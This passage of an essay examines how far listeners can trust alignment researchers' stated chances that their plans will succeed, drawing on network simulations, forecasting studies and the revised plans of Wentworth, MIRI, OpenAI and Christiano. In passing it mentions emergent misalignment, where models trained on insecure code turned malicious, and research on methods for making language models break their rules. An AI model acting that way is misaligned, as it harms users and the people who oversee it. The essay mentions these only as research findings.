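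The new treatment really is better, but both experiments happen to go slightly against it. When the four researchers share their results, their probabilities fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, so all of them now prefer the old treatment. Since using the old treatment gives them no information about the new one, they will never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher hadn't heard about the other experiment, they would still have been at 56% and would have continued testing.

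An alignment plan can suffer the same fate, because once everyone has abandoned it, nobody produces the results that might revive it.

Zollman then ran computer simulations of groups of different sizes. In some groups, everyone saw all the results. In others, the researchers formed a ring, and each saw only the results of two neighbours. The rings were more likely to end up with the better treatment, but took longer. A run of bad luck in a ring affected only a few people at first, so others kept testing the new treatment. Zollman found a similar trade-off between speed and reliability when he compared every possible network of up to six people.

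These simulated researchers shared experimental results and never deferred to anyone's opinion, so Zollman's finding implies that even honest evidence can spread too quickly. But the finding is less general than it first appeared. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. In Zollman's version, the established treatment succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

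Larger groups also benefited less from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, researchers connected in a ring found the better treatment in every simulation, and fully connected researchers found it in 99.12% of them. But the fully connected researchers took 20 rounds on average, compared with 1,977 for those in the ring. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when learning is especially hard, with few researchers, little data and options that are nearly equally good.

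Alignment may well be such a case. Some plans have only a few researchers, and early results are weak evidence about whether a plan will succeed. But learning a hundred times more slowly would be a serious problem for a field with a deadline. Rosenstock and colleagues also think it strange to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. They prefer to keep some researchers investigating an unpopular option, or to set a standard for how much evidence people need before giving up on a theory.

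One finding did hold in all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss. A group needs some diversity of belief for a while, or it may settle on a poor theory too early. Independent models are one source of that diversity, and they don't require anyone to hide results. But Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever maintains diversity can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. If stubborn researchers were still pursuing five rival plans when transformative AI arrived, their independence might have deprived the field of its best chance of finishing one.

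Researchers can also divide up the work while agreeing about which plan is better. Suppose ten researchers all think that one plan has a 30% chance of success if all ten work on it and a 24% chance if only five do. They also think that a second, unrelated plan would have a 20% chance with the other five. If they split up, the chance that at least one plan succeeds is 39%. They could do this provided that someone coordinates them or a funder pays for both plans.

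### Speaking from one's own view

Some people in the field recommend that researchers speak only from their own models, even if this makes what they say less accurate on average. They reason that a slightly worse opinion based on fresh thinking is more useful to others than a better one they have already heard. They also argue that beliefs become vaguer as they pass from person to person. Someone who adopts a view third-hand often can't say exactly what the view is, let alone what would refute it.

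Harms takes a related position on how others should treat his own confidence. He is far more pessimistic than the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (BB), but writes, "I don't want BB to update to my level of confidence". He wants BB to reason from the evidence BB can see. He also thinks that a non-expert who finishes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as pessimistic as its authors is probably making an error, because nobody should become extremely confident about a controversial subject after reading one book.

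This is sensible advice against adopting a number outright, but Harms goes further and recommends discussing ideas rather than whether someone's probability is right. This recommendation is harder to reconcile with his own explanation of his pessimism. If years of failed attempts are good evidence, and readers can't examine those attempts themselves, then his confidence is one of the few ways they can learn from the attempts. A reader who hears it could reasonably become somewhat more worried without becoming as worried as Harms.

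People who speak from their own models can still fall into groupthink. A person's friends and reading influence which objections they hear and which assumptions seem obvious, so ten people in one community may independently build nearly the same model. Social pressure can also stop people from saying what they think. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes earlier simulations in which people shared opinions and preferred to agree with those around them. Stated opinions were especially uninformative when everyone was linked to one central person. People arranged in a ring were more likely to say what they thought.

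### Too little time, and models that mislead

Nobody can build a good model of every plan. A doctoral student spends years developing an independent view of one narrow subject, and judging whether an alignment plan will succeed is harder than most thesis topics. A funder with thirty applications, or an official with a dozen other responsibilities, has to rely on other people for most of the answer. An engineer or administrator can do excellent work on a plan without having a view on whether it will succeed.

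Even full-time newcomers have trouble finding time to build their own model. Many enter AI safety through fellowships of two or three months, in which they need to produce a paper or report that will impress employers. They have little incentive to spend three weeks questioning the assumptions behind a mentor's project, or to admit that they can't explain why the project matters.

But even a partial model of a plan can help a listener. In the earlier example, he took the researcher's 80% and 5% and formed his own view only of the assumption the plan depended on. He could find that assumption by asking her where she most disagrees with her colleagues, or what would make her give up the plan. If he then explains her answer back in his own words, she can correct any mistakes, and he will find out which steps he was taking on trust.

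A poor model can be worse than none, because detailed reasoning tends to make people confident. Harms gives the example of someone who divides the next hundred years into single years and decides that a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI sounds about right for each. These seemingly cautious estimates imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century. Someone who divided the path to catastrophe into enough uncertain steps could just as easily make catastrophe look almost impossible. Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of this second mistake, which he says people at MIRI call the multiple stage fallacy.

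A listener who builds a model shouldn't automatically believe what it implies. If his model puts a plan's chance of success at 2% and several well-informed people put it at 40%, he has probably made a mistake somewhere, but he can look for it in the model.

### Giving both numbers

People can avoid much of the conflict between accuracy and independence by following Lewis's advice to publish their independent impressions and keep their overall credences for their own decisions. According to the EA Forum's entry on the idea, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk had already proposed a strict version in 2009, in which people could base their impressions only on evidence they had verified themselves.

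In the story of Ann, Bob and Carol, publishing impressions would prevent the cascade. Suppose Bob decides by coin toss to join the plan, but says that his own impression was unfavourable. Carol then knows that Ann's and Bob's impressions cancel out, and follows her own. If she later joins despite an unfavourable impression, because many earlier impressions were favourable, she can report hers too. Everyone still acts on their best estimate, and their evidence remains available to others. Bikhchandani and colleagues confirm in the survey that when people can see one another's private evidence as well as their decisions, the group eventually settles on the right choice.

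That way, people don't have to act on their less accurate opinions for the sake of the group. It also answers much of the argument for speaking only from one's own model, since a researcher can say, "My own model gives this plan 10%, but I'd bet at 30% because people I trust are more hopeful." Listeners can use the 10% as fresh evidence and see from the 30% how seriously she takes the people who disagree with her.

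Sharing reasons without any credences would also lose something. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates a group choosing between two eighteenth-century theories of burning. On the phlogiston theory, a burning substance releases something and should become lighter, while on the oxygen theory it takes something from the air and should become heavier. Eight agents could measure only the gas that the substance took up, and eight could measure only its change in weight, which favoured the oxygen theory.

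All the agents began with equal confidence in the two theories. When they shared only what they expected to observe under each theory, those who measured gas ended up favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. Sharing support mainly helped the agents who lacked the decisive evidence, and made almost no difference to those who measured weight. A listener who can't do alignment research is in much the same position as the agents who measured gas. But the simulated agents reported their support honestly, and those who favoured oxygen had good evidence for it.

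People who have spent years in the field have the most trouble separating the two numbers. A researcher who has heard her colleagues praise a plan since she was a student may not know what she would have thought of it without their influence. If she has absorbed their confidence without noticing, her reported independent impression will include it. A listener can reduce the problem by asking people for their impressions before they have discussed the plan with anyone, and by asking which of their reasons they have checked for themselves.

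## How well do researchers foresee whether research will succeed?

How much others should learn from a researcher's 50% forecast depends on how often such forecasts come true. No alignment plan has reached its deadline yet, but psychologists, medical researchers and computer scientists have compared forecasts with results for student theses, clinical trials and machine learning experiments.

### Forecasting one's own project

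In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect a project to take less time than similar projects have taken before. In one experiment from Buehler, Griffin and Ross's *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), 37 psychology students predicted how long they would need to finish their theses. On average, they predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as it could, their average prediction was only 48.6 days. Changing Minds' online guide *Planning fallacy* cites the experiment and advises planners to at least double their first estimate.

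Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not how long other people's would. When predicting their own work, they imagined the steps of their plan and paid little attention to how long similar work had taken them. They also explained past delays in ways that made the delays seem irrelevant. For example, a student who blames last term's late essay on a broken computer sees no reason to expect this term's essay to be late.

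These errors matter a great deal for a plan with a deadline. Suppose a researcher expects her plan to take six years and thinks transformative AI is eight years away. If she underestimates as badly as the thesis students did, the plan will take almost ten years and fail. Nobody knows whether the same proportion holds for projects that last years. But a listener who knows nothing about her mathematics can still ask how long comparable research programmes took, and the experiments suggest that the researcher may not have considered this when making her estimate.

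The best evidence on professional researchers comes from Jonathan Kimmelman's group at McGill University. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022), the group wrote to the scientists in charge of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. Before the outcomes were known, each gave the probability that their trial would show a statistically significant benefit on its main measure, that it would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would finish on time.

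| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
| Finishing on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. The investigators did no better than that on the scientific result, and much worse on recruitment and on finishing on time. Always giving the historical success rate for finishing on time would have scored 0.14.

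The investigators could partly predict the scientific result. If you picked one successful and one unsuccessful trial at random, there was a 76% chance that the successful one had received the higher forecast. For finishing on time, the figure was 55%, barely better than chance. But the forecasts of the scientific result were too extreme to be useful without adjustment. About a fifth of the investigators gave a significant result at least a 90% chance. As Benjamin and colleagues point out, trials are often designed to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect they test for, so investigators should rarely go above 80% even if they are sure that the treatment works.

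The results also give a rough estimate of how much a statement like Wentworth's "better than a 50/50 chance" should change a reader's probability. Of the trials that investigators thought more likely than not to show a benefit, 56% did, compared with 43% of all trials. That raises the odds of a benefit from about 0.76 to 1.27, a likelihood ratio of 1.7. Of the trials they thought more likely than not to finish on time, 14% did, compared with 13% of all trials, a ratio of about 1.05. A reader who started at 10% would move to 16% with the larger ratio and stay at about 10% with the smaller. Wentworth's statement was about working *in time*, so it depends on both kinds of judgment.

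Investigators who gave their trial's recruitment or timing a very low chance of success were more accurate than those who gave moderate forecasts, and the most confident investigators were less accurate. A listener should probably give more weight to a researcher's doubts about her own timetable than to her confidence in it.

These figures may not be reliable, because only 17% of the investigators replied, and those who did spent a few minutes on the survey and earned nothing for accuracy. Some may have stated more confidence than they felt. An alignment researcher who has thought for years about whether her plan will work might forecast better. But that would be surprising, because trial investigators can look up how many of thousands of earlier trials finished on time, and alignment researchers have no such record.

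Personal attachment may not be the main problem either. Benjamin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which neurologists forecast the results of trials. Those taking part in a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts, and both groups forecast poorly. If the same is true of alignment, a listener can't get a reliable forecast just by asking a specialist with no stake in the plan.

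### Choosing between two research ideas

Forecasting might be easier if researchers only had to say which of two ideas would do better. Wen, Si and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting a language model to break its rules, and removed the results. They gave 45 pairs to 25 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, matching the pairs to subjects the researchers knew. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it.

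The majority picked the better idea in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about the same as coin tosses would. Counting only the most accurate researcher on each topic raised this to 60%, but Wen and colleagues chose those researchers by their answers to the same pairs, so some were probably just lucky. The team also trained a language model on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. It got 64.4%, only seven more correct answers than the human majority, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

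Individual researchers agreed with the majority 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts toward it. The researchers therefore agreed only slightly more often than chance would produce, and a listener who polled five of them would have learned almost nothing about which idea was better.

The written descriptions did contain useful clues, because the trained model was right 77% of the time on the full test set of 1,585 pairs, while leading models without the special training did no better than chance. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, obtained a similar result with a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs from public rankings of AI methods, and their trained model chose the better method 77.1% of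 the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5. They didn't test human forecasters. Both studies used ideas that had worked well enough for someone to publish a score, whereas an alignment plan may fail before it produces anything to score.

Alignment researchers have been surprised by results in their own field too. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. One result can't show how often researchers are wrong, since people are more likely to run such a survey when they expect surprise. But the experiment did make any plan that assumed narrow training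 has only narrow effects look less safe.

Scientists seem to do better at judging whether a finding will replicate. Benjamin and colleagues cite several studies in which scientists bet on such questions and the market prices gave useful forecasts. But those forecasters could examine a finished experiment, while a researcher assessing their own alignment plan has to judge work that nobody has done yet.

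### Forecasts about AI

Whether a plan is ready before transformative AI arrives depends partly on how fast AI improves. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were specialists in these subjects. Others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The organisers reported on the first 38 of 172 questions to be settled in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

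Specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in either group did not beat a simple rule that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a reason to ask several researchers about a plan instead of one.

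Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures, including whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the specialists had given an average probability of 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters 10%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The specialists had given that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 2%.

On the climate questions, the specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median prediction was 0.32 million, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress in both AI and carbon capture, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon capture. An alignment plan is also a technology that its author expects to succeed, and nobody knows yet whether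 it will turn out more like AI or more like carbon capture.

More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of results. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, found by its AI agents. Todd had given such an event a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The leaders of AI companies, who have an interest in sounding optimistic, were only slightly too optimistic and came closer than most. Whether someone has a stake in the outcome is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to how accurate their forecast will be.

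Forecasts one year ahead have been more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated AI performance on a test of hacking ability by 20 percentage points. A researcher who predicts next year's experiments well may still be badly wrong about a ten-year plan.

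The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters (*A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). In spring 2026, the panel predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that an Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

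Underestimating how soon AI will advance makes the effects of the planning fallacy worse. The researcher who expected to finish in six years, two years before transformative AI, may need ten. If transformative AI also arrives in six years instead of eight, she will be four years late. AI tools might speed up her work and recover some of that time, but her 50% estimate is reasonable only if she has considered how much time they would save.

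Forecasts of catastrophe also depend on how fast AI progresses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of over a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, if AI progress was slow up to 2030. With rapid progress, the figure was 10%. If these were the only two possibilities, an expert who accepted both figures and gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the overall risk at 3.6%. An expert who gave it a 60% chance would put the risk at 6.8%. A mistake about AI progress over the next four years can therefore nearly double or halve a forecast that runs to 2100.

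Even a panel's published probability may need checking. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how the Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that 30% of the panel would say so should answer 30%, even if they think there is almost no chance of rapid progress. The Institute has since corrected the wording.

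In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on the settled short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about humanity's future than the others, so short-range records don't currently help a listener decide whether to trust the optimists or the pessimists. Short-range skill may still be useful for long-range questions, but nobody can check this yet because the answers aren't known.

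### Why people work on plans they overrate

A researcher who overrates plans as often as she underrates them can still be too optimistic about the plan she works on. Suppose she considers ten plans, and all the available evidence would support a 10% chance of success for each. She judges each plan separately, and her typical error multiplies or divides the odds by 2.7, so a 10% plan often looks like 4% or 23% to her. The plan that looks best will usually seem to have about a one in three chance, and she will probably choose to work on that one.

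James Smith and Robert Winkler, who study decision-making, named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It can occur without wishful thinking. If the plans differ in quality, the one that looks best is probably better than average but usually not as good as it looks.

A listener can correct for the curse by moving the researcher's number toward the typical value for such plans. The calculation is easiest with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 10% has log-odds of about −2.2. The corrected value is

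corrected log-odds = m + w × (s − m), where w = d² / (d² + e²)

Here m is the log-odds that a typical plan will succeed, and s is the log-odds the researcher states. d is the standard deviation of true log-odds across plans, and e is the standard deviation of researchers' errors, also in log-odds.

Suppose that plans' chances of success centre on 10% and that researchers' errors in estimating them are as large as the real differences between plans. Then w is one half, and a stated 50% becomes −2.2 + ½ × 2.2 = −1.1 in log-odds, which is odds of 1 to 3, or 25%.

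| Size of researchers' errors | w | What a stated 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Half the real differences between plans | 0.8 | 39% |
| Equal to the real differences | 0.5 | 25% |
| Twice the real differences | 0.2 | 15% |

The formula assumes that the real log-odds and the errors both follow normal distributions, and that the errors average zero and don't depend on how good a plan is. It gives the median of the possible probabilities. The mean is slightly higher, about 27% instead of 25% if d and e are both 1.

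The 10% starting point matters as much as the size of the errors, and nobody has measured it. If a typical plan has a 3% chance of success, a stated 50% shrinks to 15%. If a typical plan has a 30% chance, it shrinks only to 40%. The listener doesn't need to know how many other plans the researcher rejected. A researcher who considers 200 plans is more likely to find one that seems to have a 50% chance, but that estimate needs the same correction however many plans were considered.

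Lowering a researcher's estimate to correct for the optimizer's curse is wrong if she has already made that correction. She may have started from how often ambitious research plans succeed and allowed for her own errors before saying 50%. A listener who then lowers her number to 25% counts the same doubt twice. He could also count it twice by lowering her number for the optimizer's curse and then lowering it again because trial investigators were too optimistic. Investigators presumably ran the trials that looked most promising to them, so the curse may explain part of their optimism.

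Moving from 10% to 25% means giving the researcher's statement a likelihood ratio of 3. The trial investigators' better-than-even forecasts had a ratio of only 1.7 for scientific results and almost 1 for timing. The comparison is rough, because saying 50% is bolder in a field where most plans fail than in one where nearly half of trials succeed. But 25% may still be too high for a plan that has to meet a deadline.

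### AI forecasters as another source

A listener who doubts the researcher's forecast could ask an AI system for one. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a separate test.

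These programs have some advantages over the author of a plan. They haven't spent years on it, and they didn't choose it from a list of alternatives, so the optimizer's curse doesn't affect their forecasts in the same way. A funder can easily ask about a hundred plans, or about one plan under many different assumptions. Each new run also starts without an earlier answer to anchor on, whereas Christiano admitted that anchoring was a problem for him.

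But the questions in these contests are short-range. The examples Metaculus gives from its spring 2026 contest, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March, all had answers within months. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that this limits what anyone can conclude from the results. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the 2022 tournament supports its caution. In that tournament, short-range accuracy didn't identify which people to believe about long-term risk, and there is no evidence yet that it does for AI systems.

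An AI forecast of an alignment plan may also be less independent than it looks, because a program that searches for information about the plan may find mostly the arguments of the researcher and a few colleagues, which the listener may already have counted. Asking many programs doesn't necessarily help. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 programs lost to the professionals by 12 points, far more than the team of the best ten did.

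A program's forecasts also depend on its instructions. Metaculus tells its own programs that good forecasters put extra weight on things staying as they are, because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible for most questions about the next few months. But when a plan has to be ready before transformative AI, it could make a program overestimate the time left, the mistake human forecasters made about AI in 2022.

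AI forecasters are more useful for the early steps of a plan. A listener could ask one whether an experiment will find matching concepts in two AI systems by next summer, or which of two techniques will score higher on a test, and see within months whether the forecast was right. He would still have to work out how much each result should change his estimate of the whole plan's chance of success.

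## What became of the probabilities that alignment researchers gave their plans?

No plan has reached its deadline yet, but some researchers have reported on their plans for years, so others can compare the researchers' expectations with what happened. Wentworth's record is the most useful because he has written about his plan at the end of every year since 2021, and his probability has changed.

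### What Wentworth expected in 2021

Wentworth's research concerns natural abstraction, the idea that different minds learning from the same world come to use much the same concepts. The 2025 update to *The Plan* illustrates it with gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies uncertainty about how they are moving. After a short time, only the gas's total energy, volume and number of molecules help predict its behavior, so a human, an alien and a superintelligent AI would all have to describe it with those quantities. If everyday concepts work the same way, researchers could find them inside an AI and direct it toward a goal that people understand.

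In 2021, Wentworth's median estimate was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 10 to 15 years. He expected the field to agree on its main questions and tools in about five years, by the end of 2026, and *The Plan* describes this as a crucial part of his reasoning. He also hoped to demonstrate efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in the first half of 2022. He would change strategy only if the deadline were within 18 to 24 months, the time he allowed for building a makeshift system.

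His imaginary questioner pointed out that MIRI had made slow progress on the theory of agency and asked why he would be faster. Wentworth answered that MIRI had mostly tried to design AI with particular properties, such as the ability to prove its successors safe. He wanted to understand agents in general, including bacteria and markets, and thought a general theory would be easier to find because biology, economics and machine learning all provide data. This may well be right, but the students who underestimated how long their work would take also had reasons for thinking their earlier delays weren't relevant.

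### Better than 50%, then below it

| End of year | What Wentworth reported | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The field should agree on questions and tools in about five years | Better than 50% that the plan works in time |
| 2022 | Theory is ahead of schedule, practice slightly behind | A little higher than before |
| 2023 | A better theory of approximate concepts, and a new second step | None for the whole plan |
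| 2024 | Little hope that the field will soon agree on questions and tools | Below 50% for a good outcome |
| 2025 | The search for the next advance is "wide open, very exploratory" | None |

In 2022, Wentworth explained where his original number came from. His gut feeling had been that the plan would take about eight years, three for the main theory and five to make it work in practice. He had then allowed for the planning fallacy and unpleasant surprises. Anyone who lowered the 50% because researchers underestimate delays would have repeated a correction he had already made, although his correction may have been too small.

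The algorithms Wentworth had hoped to demonstrate that year weren't ready. He and another researcher had tried to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, and had basically failed, though a related experiment on a small image-generating network went well. He warned that when theory advances faster than expected and practice more slowly, the theory may be losing touch with reality, but he thought the gap was still too small to worry about. He gave a 40% chance that within one or two years most of the field would be working on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

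In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, the second step was to search an AI's own concepts for a suitable goal, then redirect its problem-solving toward that goal. This replaced the earlier step of building an AI that would learn human values. Wentworth described the new version as a typical path to success and said he was really working on obstacles that many possible plans would face. Someone who had adopted his 50% probability of success had to decide whether it still applied.

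Around the start of 2024, Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor. They hoped users could change a picture by changing the concepts inside an image generator, and that user feedback would improve the theory. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned little. At the end of the year, Wentworth wrote that he had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on common questions and tools. He had no firm probability of a good outcome, but it was "definitely below 50%". He and Lorell had estimated that they would need to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track.

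One reader of the 2025 update thought that progress was too slow for people who believed they were that close. This reader compared Wentworth to the thinkers Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to the most general laws, but admitted not having followed the research closely since the summer of 2024. Another reader agreed, and estimated that about 10,000 people in history had each contributed at least as much to the understanding of concepts as Wentworth had. The first reader thought this was far too harsh, at least about Wentworth's philosophical work on alignment, and ranked that work third among everyone's. An outsider could not tell from these comments how much progress Wentworth had made.

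### Did the same probability fall?

The figures from 2021 and 2024 may not measure the same thing. In 2021, Wentworth gave the probability that his plan would work in time, but in 2024 he gave the probability of a good outcome, which could happen even if his plan failed. In the 2023 version, for instance, he repeated an earlier estimate of roughly 10% that ordinary training with human feedback would be enough to align AI.

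Suppose his probability of a good outcome was 40% in 2024, and 10 percentage points of that came from cases in which his plan wasn't needed. Then the chance that his plan would bring about a good outcome was 30%. But the plan could also work technically and still not lead to a good outcome, perhaps because developers ignored it, so his probability that it would work may have been higher than 30%. Nobody can calculate from what he published how far that probability fell. He did connect the two figures, though, writing that much of his earlier optimism had come from the hoped-for change in the field, and that his probability had gone down because he no longer expected it.

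The deadline may have moved too. At the end of 2024, Wentworth guessed that people were too excited about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If he was right, he expected AI progress to stall within a year or so and artificial general intelligence to be about ten years away. If he was wrong, he thought AI might be able to improve itself in two to three years. Progress didn't stall in 2025 or 2026. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, about two years from now. If that estimate is about right, Wentworth is close to the point at which he planned to stop and build a makeshift system.

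### What a listener would have gained or lost

Someone who adopted Wentworth's 50% in 2021 without reading his reasons would have kept it for three years. If they had read his reasons, they would have known to watch whether the field was agreeing on questions and tools.

Suppose Wentworth had thought this change had a 70% chance of happening, and that his plan had a 65% chance of success with it and a 15% chance without it. He didn't publish such a breakdown, but these figures give 50% overall. Once there was no hope of the change, the probability should have dropped to 15%, and a listener who still believed 50% would have had a number more than three times too high.

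The harm from the mistake would depend on how the listener used the number. A funder of Wentworth's research would have got several years of theory from a very small team. Many funders would have paid the same for a 15% chance of success, so the exact number may hardly have mattered. A student who joined the field in 2021 expecting it to have a roadmap within five years would have lost more. By 2024, Wentworth expected to do more of the work himself, with help from a narrower group of people on narrower projects. An official who had opposed other safeguards because they thought the plan would probably work would have taken the greatest risk, and a later correction from Wentworth might have come too late to undo the decision.

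The five years are nearly over. In a sense, the field does have shared lines of research. Christiano returned this year as executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he founded. In his August 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, he describes most current work as studying how training shapes an AI's behaviour, trying to prevent malicious behaviour, and looking for signs of misalignment. But the field still lacks the general tools that Wentworth predicted for measuring things like concepts and goals. Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

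### Plans that ended or changed

OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new team, and OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. OpenAI gave no probability of success, but said it was optimistic and that success wasn't guaranteed. In May 2024, both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that the company had prioritized products over safety.

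The deadline isn't until July 2027, so other researchers could still meet the goal. But a listener who trusted Leike and Sutskever's technical optimism would have learned very little about how long the company would support them. They had no special expertise on that question to justify deferring to them, though as insiders they may have known more than most people.

MIRI started new lines of research in 2017 and reported at the end of 2020 that they had largely failed. In early 2024, it said that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would put most of its effort into policy and public communication. MIRI had long been pessimistic, so people who had adopted its view had little to revise. But the failure of its research is weaker evidence for that pessimism than it may appear, because MIRI would probably have failed whether alignment was too hard for anyone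 or MIRI had been asking the wrong questions, as Wentworth believed.

Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind on how neural networks work internally, once hoped that researchers would be able to reverse-engineer a network completely. By 2025, he considered this unlikely and preferred less ambitious methods that give partial but useful information. His change of mind should make a plan that needs a nearly complete understanding of an AI look less promising, but it should hardly affect a plan that uses partial information as one check among several.

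The outcome of Christiano's scheme of iterated amplification is less clear. He and colleagues at OpenAI tested it on simple problems in 2018, and in 2021 OpenAI researchers used a similar idea to summarise whole books, by having a model summarise short passages and then summarise the summaries. Christiano left OpenAI that year, and ARC has since pursued a different approach. His 2017 estimate of "perhaps as high as 50%" concerned what the strategy could eventually achieve, so it set no date by which it could be proved wrong. A researcher may also leave a plan for a better one without thinking any less of the first. Still, someone who had joined the scheme because of the 50% would have needed to know that Christiano had moved on.

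### When things went better than expected

In 2022, Wentworth's theory advanced considerably faster than he had expected. Even when he lowered his probability in 2024, he wrote that he and Lorell had achieved far more than he would have expected in 2020 from a team of two. But the practical work had not caught up, and a reader reminded him of his own warning about theory advancing ahead of practice. Wentworth replied that the practical work was about as hard as he had expected since then. He worried more that findings about current networks wouldn't apply to future ones.

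Christiano's predictions about the technology itself have also done well. In a 2016 post, he thought a large neural network could plausibly imitate quick human thinking, and that simple additions such as memory and attention might bring it to human level. Researchers had not yet invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He now considers the post a good description of AI in 2026, but thinks it put too much emphasis on inventing new methods and too little on scientific understanding.

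A listener in 2016 would therefore have done well to trust Christiano's picture of future AI, but less well to adopt his views on which research would matter most. Wentworth's good surprises also concerned only part of the plan, and success depends on every part, so faster progress on theory doesn't help much if nobody can apply it before the deadline.

### Should a researcher have seen the revision coming?

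When a researcher lowers a probability, critics may say that the original number was careless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined when this kind of criticism is fair, using forecasts of AI catastrophe as his main example. His starting point is a basic rule of Bayesian updating. A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. In symbols,

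credence now = q₁ × p₁ + q₂ × p₂ + …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the possible later credences and q₁, q₂ and so on are their probabilities.

Someone who expects their credence to end up lower on average should therefore lower it now. But people can sometimes predict the direction in which their credence will probably move. Carlsmith imagines a person who gives an 80% chance that a future AI model will be frighteningly capable, and who would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their current credence in catastrophe should be 42%. It has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32, so a rise is likely even though the expected change is zero.

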